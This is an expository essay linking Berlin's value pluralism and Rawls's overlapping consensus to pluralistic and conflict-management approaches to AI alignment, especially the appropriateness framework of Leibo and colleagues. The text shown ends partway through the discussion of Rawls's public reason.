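# Political theories of lasting disagreement as precedents for pluralist AI alignment: Berlin, Rawls, Gray and Mouffe

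## What is the conflict-management view of AI alignment?

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as they should. A chatbot starts as a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. That alone does not make it helpful, honest or safe, so developers train it further. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers those people preferred. Alignment researchers study whether such training works, and in particular whether a very capable system would pursue the goals its makers intended. They also study what those goals should be.

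People disagree about whose values should count in alignment. *Position* (2026), a paper on the proper target of alignment, points out that standard RLHF largely treats disagreement among raters as noise to average away. But averaging is itself a choice about whose values count. One response is pluralistic alignment, which *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) defines as the capacity to represent and navigate several, possibly conflicting, value systems within one AI framework. In one technical version, the developer trains a family of policies $\pi(y \mid x, w)$, where the answer $y$ depends on the request $x$ and a vector of weights $w$. The user can shift the weights, say from safety towards helpfulness, or from one political leaning to another.

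Adjustable weights give each user a more congenial assistant, but they do not settle what a shared system should do when its users want different things and it can only do one. The conflict-management view addresses this problem. It holds that AI should help people with lasting disagreements to coexist, without first converging on shared values. *Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed version called the appropriateness framework. Five of the six authors work at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They state in a disclaimer that the opinions are their own, not those of Google DeepMind as a whole or its broader community of safety researchers.

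### An optional axiom

They argue that much thinking about alignment rests on an often unstated assumption, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence: given enough time, information and reasoning ability, and freedom from bias and coercion, rational agents will end up with one correct set of beliefs, values or plans. If that is true, present disagreement is a temporary obstacle and AI developers have a definite goal.

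Their main example is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a target for AI that the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. An AI built this way would act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were improved in other ways. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, retell a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's essay. Religious fundamentalists who are about to finish a superintelligent AI imagine that an atheist had built one first. Each side looks for arguments that would persuade the other not to build its own morality into the machine. Each accepts the other's arguments, and so they discover that they share one extrapolated volition.

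Leibo and colleagues suspect that the axiom is independent of the rest of AI safety and ethics, much as Euclid's parallel axiom is independent of the rest of geometry, though they do not claim to refute it. Euclid's axiom gives the geometry of a flat plane. Assuming that parallel lines converge gives elliptic geometry, which suits the surface of a sphere, and assuming that they diverge gives hyperbolic geometry. Each geometry is consistent, and the choice depends on what one wants to study. So Leibo and colleagues drop convergence, treat disagreement as basic and permanent, and try to build an approach to AI safety on that assumption.

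The analogy is weaker than it may seem. Mathematicians proved that the parallel axiom is independent by constructing models in which the other axioms hold and that one fails. Nobody has written down the other axioms of AI ethics, so "suspect" is the right word. Even a proof of independence would not show whether people's moral views would converge. On that question, Leibo and colleagues cite evidence that some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think, and that people routinely depend on inherited practices without understanding why they work. This is decent evidence about people as they are, but only indirect evidence about what ideally informed people would conclude. It does suggest that nobody should plan on convergence soon.

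A reader of the forum version of *Societal and technological progress* objected that CEV does not impose agreement on anyone, since it acts only where human values already cohere. Yudkowsky's definition does contain that condition. The reply was that someone from a particular culture has to turn the idea into a working procedure, and people outside that culture can see imposition where those inside it see coherence. This seems right about any CEV that a particular laboratory might build, but it does not refute the abstract idea, a point more or less conceded in the reply.

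### From shared values to living together

Without the axiom, the question "How do we align AI with human values?" loses its basis, because it presupposes a single coherent set of values to align with. Leibo and colleagues replace it with "How can we live together?" and borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of moral progress as sewing a many-coloured quilt. They argue that societies already function with a great deal of internal misalignment. Members of a legislature, for example, can disagree on almost everything and still pass laws, provided they keep to its rules and precedents.

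People can settle a practical question while leaving a deep one open. In 2017, for example, New Zealand granted the Whanganui River legal personhood. According to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), the law recognises the river as an ancestor of the local Māori people without declaring it conscious. It also gives two legal traditions a workable way to govern the same water.

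Readers who worry mainly about catastrophe may feel that this view sidesteps their concern. One forum commenter, who expected superhuman AI before 2028, complained about pleasant talk of making chatbots polite. The authors answered that the harm from out-of-place behaviour grows with the authority people give AI systems. The paper assumes that some gap will always remain between what people want and what developers can encode, and it examines how to keep that gap from causing violent instability. It treats power-seeking by machines or people as expected. It sees the danger in any one party or tight coalition actually gaining overwhelming power, and its remedy is institutions that monitor and impose sanctions.

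On this account, even survival is not an agreed goal. Nearly everyone opposes human extinction in the abstract, but a concrete plan to prevent it has to specify which near-term sacrifices are acceptable and who must make them, and this revives the old disagreements. This is a good point about politics, but the account's confidence in institutions is harder to assess. To deal with AI systems that can manipulate the feedback meant to correct them, Leibo and colleagues call for decentralised mechanisms that grow stronger under attack, though they say more about what is needed than about how to achieve it.

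### Mistakes, conflicts and kinds of disagreement

Leibo and colleagues describe the outlook they reject using a contrast from *Conflict Vs. Mistake*, a 2018 Slate Star Codex post by Scott Alexander, who credits the idea to one of his commenters. Mistake theorists treat politics as a kind of medicine. In their view, the state is ill, everyone is a doctor, and debate helps the doctors find the right treatment. Conflict theorists treat politics as war between blocs with opposed interests, in which debate has at best a minor role. Alexander leaned towards mistake theory, but with less assurance than before.

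CEV is a pure form of mistake theory, which holds that disagreement comes from error and that better thinking removes it. Leibo and colleagues place themselves nearer to conflict theory, but with a large reservation, since they want nobody to be beaten, while Alexander's conflict theorist wants the People to beat the Elites. Their view is closer to that of the "hard" conflict theorists Alexander mentions in an aside, who see clashes between worldviews that are different but comprehensible. His example is a clash between people who want to end poverty by spreading modern industrial civilisation and people who want to preserve traditional cultures.

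The label "conflict" therefore covers two different things, and with plain error added there are three kinds of disagreement to keep apart.

Much of the disagreement about AI is factual, concerning what is true or what will happen. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) observes that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who put other goals first must do so because they find a takeover implausible. *Why They Disagree* (2025) similarly finds, from arguments made on Lex Fridman's podcast, that prominent optimists and pessimists differ mainly in their causal models and forecasts, and much less in their morals. Evidence can in principle settle such disputes, though perhaps slowly. An earlier project brought small groups of opposing experts together for months, but their views converged little.

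People with different interests can disagree even when they agree on all the facts. In Alexander's example, an employee asks the boss for a pay rise. Both may know exactly what the firm earns and still want the money to go to different places. They can bargain and settle on an amount in between.

In a conflict over values, the parties disagree about what matters or what is right. Leibo and colleagues give the example of fairness, which may mean equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort, or upholding an established hierarchy. More data will not resolve this disagreement, and someone who thinks an arrangement is unjust may refuse to accept it in return for compensation.

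Most real quarrels mix all three, but an AI system has to tell them apart. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) includes test prompts in which users press an assistant to agree with them. It labels the claim that vaccines cause autism as incorrect and the claim that mandatory voting is authoritarian as contested. An assistant that deferred equally to both claims would mishandle one of them.

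On this point the 2025 paper is in some tension with itself. It largely rejects the line between fact and opinion, arguing that each community's standards of evidence are as contingent as its etiquette. Yet it also distinguishes disputes that better information might resolve from disputes rooted in incompatible values or worldviews, and prescribes conflict management only for the latter. Its argument depends on that distinction, because without it the vaccine question would also call for coexistence.

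### Thick and thin morality

The political theorist Michael Walzer offers part of an explanation for why values are so stubborn. In *Thick and Thin*, first published in 1994, Walzer (2019) examines two interrelated kinds of moral argument. Thick morality is the detailed moral life of a particular culture, with its own ideas of honour, duty or piety. Thin morality consists of the few demands that recur in many thick moralities, and it does not exist apart from them. According to the review *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin* in Law & Liberty, these demands include objections to tyranny, brutality and oppression of the poor, and they allow people to march in support of strangers abroad.

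Leibo and colleagues therefore warn that engineers who try to give a machine only the thin core will include a good part of their own thick morality without noticing. Their reason is that people feel the breach of a local rule as strongly as the breach of a widely shared one, and cannot tell the two apart from inside their own culture. This warning goes further than Walzer's distinction requires. If nobody could ever identify the shared part, his marchers could not know that they had a common cause. The warning holds best for people who consult only their own culture's vocabulary, which is a reason to ask several communities before setting a system's rules.

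### Appropriateness and the four design principles

The framework replaces a common core with appropriateness, a community's shared sense of what conduct, dress or speech a situation calls for. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) model people as deciding what to do by answering three questions: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this? Communities sustain the answers through sanctions that range from a frown to imprisonment. Norms can be explicit, like laws, or implicit, like the distance to keep from a conversation partner, which people observe without being able to state the rule. On this theory, even carefully weighing costs and benefits is a practice that people learn to use where their community expects it. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge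 that "appropriate" describes what a community approves and does not mean "morally good".

On this view, an AI system fails when it behaves in a way that doesn't suit its setting. Leibo and colleagues propose four design principles to prevent this. One is contextual grounding, which means giving the system the information that people use without thinking, such as the region, the roles of those present or a local holiday. A model that cannot tell a quiet library from a crowded casino has to speak everywhere in a way that would be acceptable in the library, which makes it bland. They admit that the data needed to describe a context are often private.

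Community customization lets different groups shape the systems they use. For example, the same underlying model could run a comedy-writing assistant that is allowed to swear and a kindergarten teacher's assistant that isn't.

Continual adaptation means that systems keep learning from approval and disapproval after release, because norms change. Informal disapproval made smoking in public less acceptable within a fairly short time, and mask-wearing spread very quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. A model trained before such a change and never updated would keep giving advice based on the old norms.

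The last principle, polycentric governance, divides decisions among several overlapping centres of authority, including users, app developers, platforms and regulators. In the comedy case, the company that supplies the base model would keep its fundamental safety guardrails, the app's developer would decide how coarse the jokes may be, and a regulator could set rules that both must follow.

None of this requires people to agree, so something else has to keep them within the rules. Leibo and colleagues name four things that can. The first is perceived legitimacy, as when a litigant accepts an unfavourable ruling because the procedure was valid. The second is coercion, as when the United States government enforced school desegregation after *Brown v. Board of Education*. The third is self-interest, since powerful groups may uphold a system that benefits them even if others resent it. The fourth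 is inertia, the persistence of established practice. Under these pressures, many people behave as if they agreed with the rules while continuing to disagree. This description is plausible, but only legitimacy gives the losing side a reason to regard the outcome as acceptable, and the other three could sustain a bad order about as well as a good one.

### Why political theory

Under the framework, communities may customise their systems only within broader societal constraints. The base provider's guardrails stay in place, and certain acts, such as war crimes, remain condemned. These are the minimum terms that, in a theory of coexistence, every party must follow whatever its values. Somebody has to choose them and decide how to respond to groups that reject them.

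Alignment researchers have begun to look outside their field for help with this. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses an approach inspired by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which people agree on how to decide particular cases while differing on the principles behind them. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) considers "fair process" views, which require the parties to agree only on a decision procedure they regard as legitimate. Political theorists have worked on the same problem for much longer. Isaiah Berlin, John Rawls, John Gray and Chantal Mouffe all wrote about people who will not come to agree. They differ on questions that the AI proposal mostly leaves open, such as whether a lasting peace needs shared moral principles or only shared advantage, and how much any settlement favours those who had the power to write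 it.

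## What did Berlin claim about conflicts between values?

The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known statement of value pluralism, the claim that genuine values are many, can conflict, and do not all fit on one scale of better and worse. He made this statement at the end of *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture as a professor at Oxford. According to the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library, the lecture has been his most discussed and contested text ever since.

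Most of the lecture compares two ideas of freedom. Negative liberty is the absence of interference by other people. Positive liberty is self-government, either individually or through a group one belongs to. Berlin thought that both met deep human needs, but he noticed that people could lose almost all of their negative liberty and still call themselves free because "their" nation, class or party ruled. In the closing section, he blamed the worst of these cases on the belief that all good things must in the end be compatible.

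### The attack on monism

Berlin called this belief monism, and in *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988) he divided it into three assumptions. The first is that every genuine question has only one true answer. The second is that there is a reliable way to find the true answers, even if nobody has found it yet. The third is that the true answers fit together, so that someone who knew them all would know how to live. Anyone who accepts all three has reason to expect the rational convergence that Leibo and colleagues decline to assume.

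Berlin mainly challenged the third assumption. If two genuine goods exclude each other, then "What is the perfect life?" has no single true answer for any method to find. His evidence was everyday experience, in which justice conflicts with generosity and public loyalties with private ones. The political theorist Crowder (2017) explains in *The Philosophy of History* that Berlin meant conflicts that lie in the goods themselves, such as the benefits of married and single life. More time or money would not let anyone have both in full, whereas a person who can't visit both the library and the cinema on one day only lacks time. Even a good choice between such goods may therefore, in Berlin's words, "entail an irreparable loss".

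Berlin also thought monism was dangerous. If a final harmony is within reach, almost any sacrifice to achieve it seems justified, and he blamed this reasoning for much of the killing done in the name of justice, progress or the nation. His warning is about what people do with monism and does not show that it is false. The danger also seems to come at least as much from certainty, since a monist who doubted that he knew what the final harmony was would have good reason not to kill for it.

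Nobody has proved value pluralism. Crowder concedes that further experience might dissolve conflicts that now look permanent, but he calls pluralism a safe wager. He points to the regret that people feel even after choosing well, since a correct formula for ranking values should leave them nothing to regret. This regret is some evidence for pluralism, but a monist can explain some of it, for instance when a choice helps one person and hurts another. Crowder's better argument is that more than two thousand years of Western philosophy have not produced a convincing formula.

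### Incompatible and incommensurable

Monism is consistent with some goods being incompatible, meaning that people cannot have both in full. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, can accept that people must often give up one good to get another, and still compare the two by the welfare in each. In *Pluralism and Liberalism* (1994), Berlin and the moral philosopher Bernard Williams defend the stronger claim that values can be incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure, such as welfare, and that no general rule, such as "justice always comes before loyalty", settles their conflicts.

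Many philosophers apply the word "incommensurable" to particular options as well as to values in general. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, call two things incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. The small-improvement argument is meant to show that this relation is different from a tie.

The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Suppose that neither career is better than the other, and that the legal career is then improved by a slightly higher salary. If the two careers had been equally good, the raise would make the legal career better than the musical one. But it seems wrong that a small raise should settle a choice between law and music. If the legal career is still not better after the raise, then the two careers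 were not equally good before it.

The same judgements rule out scoring each career with a single number. Suppose a function $v$ gives every option a number, and one option is better than another exactly when its number is higher. Neither career is better, so neither number is higher, and $v(A) = v(B)$. The rise is an improvement, so $v(A^+) > v(A)$. Then $v(A^+) > v(B)$, which would make $A^+$ better than $B$, contrary to the judgement that it is not.

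One natural repair is to give each option a range of numbers and count an option as better only when its whole range lies above the other's, but this cannot handle small improvements to both careers. With $A$ at 5, $A^+$ at 6 and $B$ running from 3 to 9, $A^+$ is better than $A$, and neither is better or worse than $B$, as required. A small improvement to the musical career should not settle the choice either. Let $B^+$ be that career with slightly better concert halls. To beat $B$, its range must start above 9, which also puts it above both legal careers, so the better concert halls do settle the choice. Other ranges have the same problem. If $A^+$ beats $A$ but not $B$, its range starts above all of $A$ and no higher than the top of $B$. Any $B^+$ that beats $B$ must then beat $A$ as well.

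Separate scores for pay, artistic worth and so on do represent the case. $A^+$ beats $A$ on pay and matches it on everything else, while neither legal career beats the musical one on every score. But these scores don't settle the choice between law and music, and combining them into a single total with any fixed weights creates the same problem again.

Some philosophers reject the judgements about the two careers. Perhaps one career is better and people lack the knowledge to see it. Or perhaps "better" is vague, like "bald", and it is neither true nor false that law is the better choice. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, agrees that in some hard cases neither option is better and the two are not equal, but she denies that this makes them incomparable. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out her argument, we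 imagine a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. It would be odd if one small step back up the line made comparison impossible, so he is comparable with Michelangelo too. Chang says that the two are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her later paper, *Parity, interval value, and choice*, offers a proof that ranges of numbers cannot represent this relation.

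Berlin's case does not depend much on who is right in this dispute. Parity and vagueness both leave some choices that no ranking settles. It would be a bigger problem for him if there were hidden facts about which career is better. Even then, part of the claim he made with Williams could be true, because justice might matter more in one case and loyalty in the next, with no general rule to predict which.

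### Why pluralism is not relativism

Berlin denied that the lack of a universally correct ranking of values makes every ranking equally good. Crowder distinguishes relativists, who hold that there are many perspectives, from pluralists, who hold that there are many goods and that at least some of them have authority over everyone.

Berlin's main evidence was that people can understand values they do not share. He wrote of a common human horizon, the basic interests that all people have and that cultures interpret in very different ways. A visitor to an unfamiliar culture can, with some imagination, see why someone might live as its members do without wanting to join them. Berlin sometimes identified a narrower core within this horizon, made up of values that all or most societies endorse. Crowder's example is human sacrifice. Outsiders can understand its purpose without approving of it, so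 it falls inside the horizon but arguably outside the core.

This is a good answer to a relativist who thinks that people cannot understand other cultures. It is weaker against a relativist who accepts that they can but denies that anything makes either side right, because people can also understand a view that is mistaken.

Berlin set limits on what any authority may do. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* he lists acts that remain inhuman even when a sovereign makes them legal, among them torture, punishment under retroactive laws and the massacre of minorities. The rules against such acts are his minimum terms. He did not derive them from a single principle, but thought people had accepted them so widely and for so long that they had become part of what it means to be a normal human being. This basis is fragile, since many societies also accepted slavery and judicial torture for a long time.

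### Does pluralism support liberalism?

Berlin was a liberal, and in 1958 he wrote as if pluralism led to liberalism, referring to "the measure of 'negative' liberty that it entails". He reasoned that people value the freedom to choose so highly because they cannot avoid choosing between ultimate ends. This argument has a gap, because a ruler could agree that somebody has to choose and decide to do it on everyone's behalf.

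Crowder raised a related objection in 1994. He argued that if no value always comes first, then liberty does not either, and a pluralist can always ask "why not the illiberal option?" In his view, the pluralist's reasons cannot settle that question, so the choice comes down to preference.

Berlin and Williams replied that Crowder had confused two claims. Pluralists hold that reason does not require one value to take priority in every case, but this does not commit them to the view that reason has nothing to contribute in a particular case, which Berlin and Williams call "obviously false". In their example, as Crowder later filled it in, a trial judge has good reason to put justice before loyalty, while a parent at her child's football match has good reason to put loyalty first. Other people can discuss such judgements and often come to share them.

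This refutes the charge that pluralism makes every choice arbitrary, but it gives less support to liberalism. A liberal constitution protects certain liberties against claims that nobody has yet made, so it is more than a judgement about one case. Berlin and Williams allow that simple, public rules suit some matters of policy better than case-by-case judgement, but a theocracy can publish such rules too. Berlin and Williams also doubt that such abstract argument is the best way to approach the question, and expect to learn more from history.

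In his 1995 book *Isaiah Berlin*, the philosopher John Gray attacked the argument that, if no ranking of values is uniquely rational, a state never has sufficient reason to impose one. *The Value-Pluralism and Liberalism Problem Revisited* (Polanowska-Sygulska, 2019) quotes his reply that an illiberal regime need only claim that its ranking belongs to a worthwhile way of life that could not survive without it. The regime need not claim that the ranking is the only rational one, or even better than others. Gray concluded that pluralism and liberalism are rivals, and he came to favour a modus vivendi, terms of peace that parties keep because peace serves their interests.

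Polanowska-Sygulska put Gray's argument to Berlin in 1995. He first answered that such a regime would still have to be liberal towards the rest of the world, or it would not be pluralist. That answer offers little to dissenters inside the regime. She then reminded him that he had denied any logical connection between pluralism and liberalism in an earlier interview, and that he had read Machiavelli as a forerunner of pluralism but not a liberal. In a letter of April 1997 he conceded that Gray was "perfectly right" about the logic. He still saw a psychological link, because people who understand other ways of life tend to tolerate them, and toleration is at the heart of liberalism. This is plausible as a tendency, although some people understand their enemies very well without tolerating them.

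Value pluralism does not entail liberalism, as Berlin eventually said himself. Gray goes further and claims that the two are rivals, but Polanowska-Sygulska argues, correctly, that this does not follow. A person can hold both without contradiction, as Raz does.

Other political theorists, including William Galston in *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), have tried to repair the step from value pluralism to liberalism. *Four Strikes for Pluralist Liberalism* treats Galston's book as representative of a wider revival. In *Value pluralism does not support liberalism*, Richard Arneson summarises the argument as the claim that because there are many incommensurable goods, people should be free to live as they choose so long as they do not harm others in certain ways. Arneson rejects the inference. Gray's illiberal regime suggests one weakness in it, because such a regime defends its laws as necessary to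 a way of life without having to show that this way of life is best. A defender can answer that coercion always needs a stronger justification than that. But then the argument depends heavily on a presumption against coercion, and anyone who grants that presumption already accepts most of liberalism.

Crowder, meanwhile, changed sides, and by 2002 he was defending a liberalism based on pluralism. He had already argued, in *John Gray's Pluralist Critique of Liberalism* (Crowder, 1998), that Gray exaggerated the reach of his critique. One of Crowder's arguments for liberalism is that people who take the full range of human goods seriously should favour institutions that let people pursue as many of them as possible, and that liberal rights have a strong claim to do this best. Polanowska-Sygulska objected that he had derived a duty to promote many values from the mere fact that there are many.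 Crowder answered that he had started from the value judgement that these goods make human lives go better, and she accepted the correction.

A harder question for Crowder is whether to count diversity across the world or among the options open to each person. A world of very different traditional societies might contain more ways of life than a world of liberal ones, even if each person had fewer to choose from. Crowder stresses the individual because he thinks people who face incommensurable options need to think for themselves. Adherents of many traditions would dispute giving personal autonomy so much weight. He also argues that modern prosperity has made freedom more valuable than it used to be, and suggests that illiberal capitalism in East Asia is likely to be a passing phase, though that forecast could turn out wrong.

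### Value pluralism and the fact of disagreement

Value pluralism is a claim about values, so disagreement between people does not prove it. Astronomers once disagreed about whether the Earth moves, and one side was wrong. A monist can say that one side is wrong in moral disagreements too. Pluralism could also be true in a society where everyone had learned to put honour above mercy, because the mercy they gave up would still be a real loss. A person can even face a conflict of values alone, as when choosing between law and music.

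If value pluralism is true, two sincere and well-informed people may resolve the same conflict between values differently without either being mistaken, so better reasoning need not bring them to agree. But a political theory that rests on value pluralism has to persuade citizens that it is true, and many will refuse, such as a devout believer or a Marxist who expects a final harmony. These citizens must share the state too. Rawls starts instead from reasonable pluralism, a claim about the outlooks that free institutions produce, and so leaves open whether Berlin was right about values.

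## How does Rawls's overlapping consensus work?

The American philosopher John Rawls worked with Berlin at Oxford as a young man, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, and later taught at Harvard for more than thirty years. He became famous for *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which defends a view he called justice as fairness. In it he asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it, their talents or their idea of a good life. He answers that they would put equal basic liberties first, followed by fair equality of opportunity and an economy in which inequalities benefit the worst off as much as possible.

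Rawls also had to show that a society built on these principles would last. He argued that people who grew up in it would come to see acting justly as part of their own good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* reports that he later found an inconsistency in the book and recast this argument. He had expected nearly everyone to accept the same moral theory, but his principles guarantee freedom of thought, and people who think freely arrive at different religions and philosophies. The just society would therefore undermine the agreement it depended on.

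Rawls set out a new account in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987) and developed it in *Political Liberalism* (2005), the expanded edition of his 1993 book. *Rawls on political liberalism* (2011) quotes the book's central question, which is how a just society can last when its citizens are "profoundly divided by reasonable though incompatible religious, philosophical, and moral doctrines".

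### Why free people keep disagreeing

Rawls calls an outlook such as Catholicism, utilitarianism or Kant's moral philosophy a comprehensive doctrine, because it covers much of life, including personal virtue and what makes a life worthwhile. In the 1987 essay, he treats the variety of these doctrines as a permanent feature of democracy. Free institutions let it persist and perhaps grow, and only an oppressive state could keep everyone within one doctrine.

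By 1993 Rawls was calling this fact reasonable pluralism. Some disagreement comes from ignorance, bias or self-interest, but he thought much disagreement would remain even among careful people of good will. He called the causes of this remaining disagreement the burdens of judgment. Evidence on hard questions is complex and conflicting, and people who agree on what is relevant may still weigh it differently. Moral concepts are vague in borderline cases. People's whole experience shapes their judgments, and that experience varies greatly in a modern society. Often there are serious moral reasons on both sides. Finally, no society has room for every value, a point Rawls credited to Berlin.

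Most of these burdens would affect people even if Berlin were wrong and every moral question had one true answer. Jurors, for example, can disagree in good faith about whether a defendant committed a crime, even though that question has one true answer. Rawls is just as cautious about incommensurability. He treats it as a political fact, meaning only that citizens have no agreed public method for ranking their ideas of the good.

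### A conception that stands free of doctrine

Since no comprehensive doctrine can win everyone's free agreement, Rawls looks for something narrower, a political conception of justice that applies only to a society's main political, social and economic institutions. Its public defence draws on ideas that citizens of a democracy already know from their public life, not on any comprehensive doctrine. The main idea is that of society as a fair system of cooperation between free and equal people.

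This rules out some kinds of liberalism as a public basis for politics, including Kant's, which rests on an ideal of autonomy, and John Stuart Mill's, which rests on an ideal of individuality. Many citizens share neither ideal. Rawls describes his method as applying "the principle of toleration to philosophy itself". Citizens may have their own grounds for believing that the political conception is true, but those who defend it in public neither assert nor deny any such grounds.

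Rawls's description of a citizen is an example of the method. He defines a full member of society as anyone with the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, note that this definition must not rely on controversial views about personal identity, the mind or the soul. They argue that an AI system with no feelings could in principle satisfy it, though they do not think current systems do. Readers who find that conclusion absurd may want the definition to include more metaphysics than Rawls allowed.

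At a minimum, Rawls requires a political conception of this kind to specify basic rights, liberties and opportunities, give them special priority over claims about the general good, and ensure that everyone has enough material means to use them. By 1997 he regarded justice as fairness as only one of a family of liberal conceptions that meet these conditions.

### Three routes to freedom of conscience

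An overlapping consensus exists when people with opposed doctrines support the same political conception, each for their own moral reasons. Rawls compares the shared principles to theorems that follow from different premises. His model case has three views, each of which gives its holders a different reason to support freedom of conscience. The philosopher Iason Gabriel later proposed overlapping consensus as one possible basis for aligning AI.

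A religious citizen may hold that God wants only freely given faith, so worship under threat is worthless and the state should not compel it. A follower of Mill may believe that people live well only if they examine and choose their own deepest commitments, which they cannot do if the state punishes heresy. A third citizen has no complete philosophy of life, but supports freedom of conscience because fair cooperation between equals requires it. She thinks this reason normally outweighs any reasons against it. The three would disagree sharply about salvation, but all of them would object if the government closed a mosque.

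In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls calls the work of the legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im a "perfect example" of overlapping consensus. An-Na'im follows the Sudanese author Mahmoud Mohamed Taha in distinguishing Muhammad's earlier teachings at Mecca from his later ones at Medina. He regards the Mecca teachings as Islam's eternal message and the Medina teachings as a practical adaptation to the seventh century. On his reading, divine law supports constitutional government, equality between men and women, and freedom of religion, and non-Muslims can support the same principles for other reasons.

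The example shows that a person can join an overlapping consensus from Islamic premises. It is weak evidence of how many Muslims do, since An-Na'im presents his reading as a correction of the traditional one. Rawls admits that an overlapping consensus is often impossible until people change some firmly held beliefs.

### Why a truce is not enough

Rawls contrasts this kind of agreement with a modus vivendi, a peace based on interests, which Gray came to favour. His standard example of a modus vivendi is a treaty between two states with opposed aims. Each state makes sure that neither would gain by breaking the treaty and that both know this. Each then honours the treaty out of national interest, including its interest in a reputation for honouring treaties. But each remains ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change.

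His other case is Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both held that a ruler has a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy. They could tolerate each other where neither was strong enough to win, but either would have stopped once it became dominant. Rawls's test is therefore whether each side would keep the terms if it gained the upper hand.

The religious citizen in the model case would still support religious liberty if her church gained a majority, because she believes that a majority would not make forced worship any more valuable to God. Rawls is less sure about utilitarians. If suppressing a minority's liberties would raise total welfare, a straightforward utilitarian seems to have a reason to suppress them. Rawls hopes that some revised version of utilitarianism can support basic rights indirectly, as a means to the greatest welfare in the long run.

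The 1997 essay adds a harder case, in which citizens accept constitutional liberties as moral principles, but only while their own outlook keeps its influence. They would resist or disobey the law if their numbers fell, even if their rights remained fully secure. For Rawls, this society also lacks "stability for the right reasons", by which he means stability secured by firm allegiance to a democratic society's political ideals and values. He asks a great deal of believers, who must "give up forever the hope" of amending the constitution to put their religion in charge and stay loyal to a constitution under which their faith may decline.

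This kind of stability depends on citizens' motives, so outsiders may be unable to see it. Rawls imagines several faiths that would all like to impose themselves but expect their numbers to stay roughly equal. He grants that they might live under a constitution much like that of the United States, with full religious liberty. An observer could watch such a country for a long time without learning whether its citizens kept the peace on principle. The difference matters to Rawls partly because the peace may break down if the balance of numbers changes, and partly because of the moral quality of public life. *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation* emphasizes the second concern, which is that citizens should support just terms from a desire to act justly. A person could share that ideal and still doubt that a peace based on interests is as fragile as Rawls supposed, since his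 two examples do not settle the historical question.

### From truce to consensus

Rawls needed to explain how a society could reach such a consensus. He begins with people who reluctantly accept liberal institutions as a modus vivendi, because the only alternative is endless civil war. This is roughly how toleration began after the Reformation.

Few citizens have worked out whether their religion or philosophy entails liberal principles, merely permits them or conflicts with them, so they can then come to value liberal institutions directly. They see that fixed basic rights lower the stakes of politics, because nobody has to fear losing those rights at the next election. They also see others doing their part, and Rawls assumes that people come to trust those who visibly do so. If they later notice a conflict between liberal principles and their wider beliefs, many will adjust the beliefs.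 Rawls suggests that it is hard to keep believing that people are damned after cooperating with them on fair terms for a long time.

In 1987 Rawls described the move from a truce to an overlapping consensus as a single development. By 1993 he had divided it into two steps, with a constitutional consensus between them. At that middle stage, citizens accept certain liberal principles as principles, no longer only as a truce. But the agreement is shallow, because it does not rest on any shared idea of citizens or society, and narrow, because it mainly covers democratic procedures, such as elections, and the political rights that go with them.

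Rawls describes pressures that deepen and widen this initial agreement. Political groups have to win over people outside their own faith or movement, so they learn to argue from ideas that others share. Judges who interpret the constitution need some account of what its rights are for. Protecting voting and free political speech also leaves much unsettled, including wider freedom of conscience and the material needs people must meet before they can take part in public life. As citizens settle these matters on common grounds, they move towards an overlapping consensus.

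Rawls calls the story a conjecture. The best evidence for it may be the Catholic Church's change of position on religious freedom, which the Church long rejected as a principle and then endorsed at the Second Vatican Council in 1965. In a 1998 letter to his publisher, Rawls cites Catholicism since that council as a religion that can support constitutional democracy. The case fits his account well, but the Church had also lost much of its political power by 1965, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from long cooperation and how much from weakness.

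### Public reason and the duty of civility

Citizens who agree on principles also need to agree on how to argue about applying them. Otherwise, Rawls says, their agreement on principles is "worthless". If one person tests a law against scripture and another against a theory of human welfare, neither can show the other that the law is just. Rawls calls the shared way of arguing "public reason". It relies on political values that all can accept as free and equal citizens, on common sense, and on undisputed scientific findings.

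Rawls's idea of public reason responds to a concern about coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* quotes his remark that "political power is always coercive power", and he thinks its use must therefore be justified to the people who live under it. His standard is the criterion of reciprocity. People who propose basic terms must think it at least reasonable for others to accept those terms as equals, without being dominated or manipulated. Rawls gives the example of Michael Servetus, whom the Protestant reformer John Calvin wanted to burn for heresy. Servetus could understand Calvin's reasons, but nobody could expect him to accept them as a free and equal citizen.

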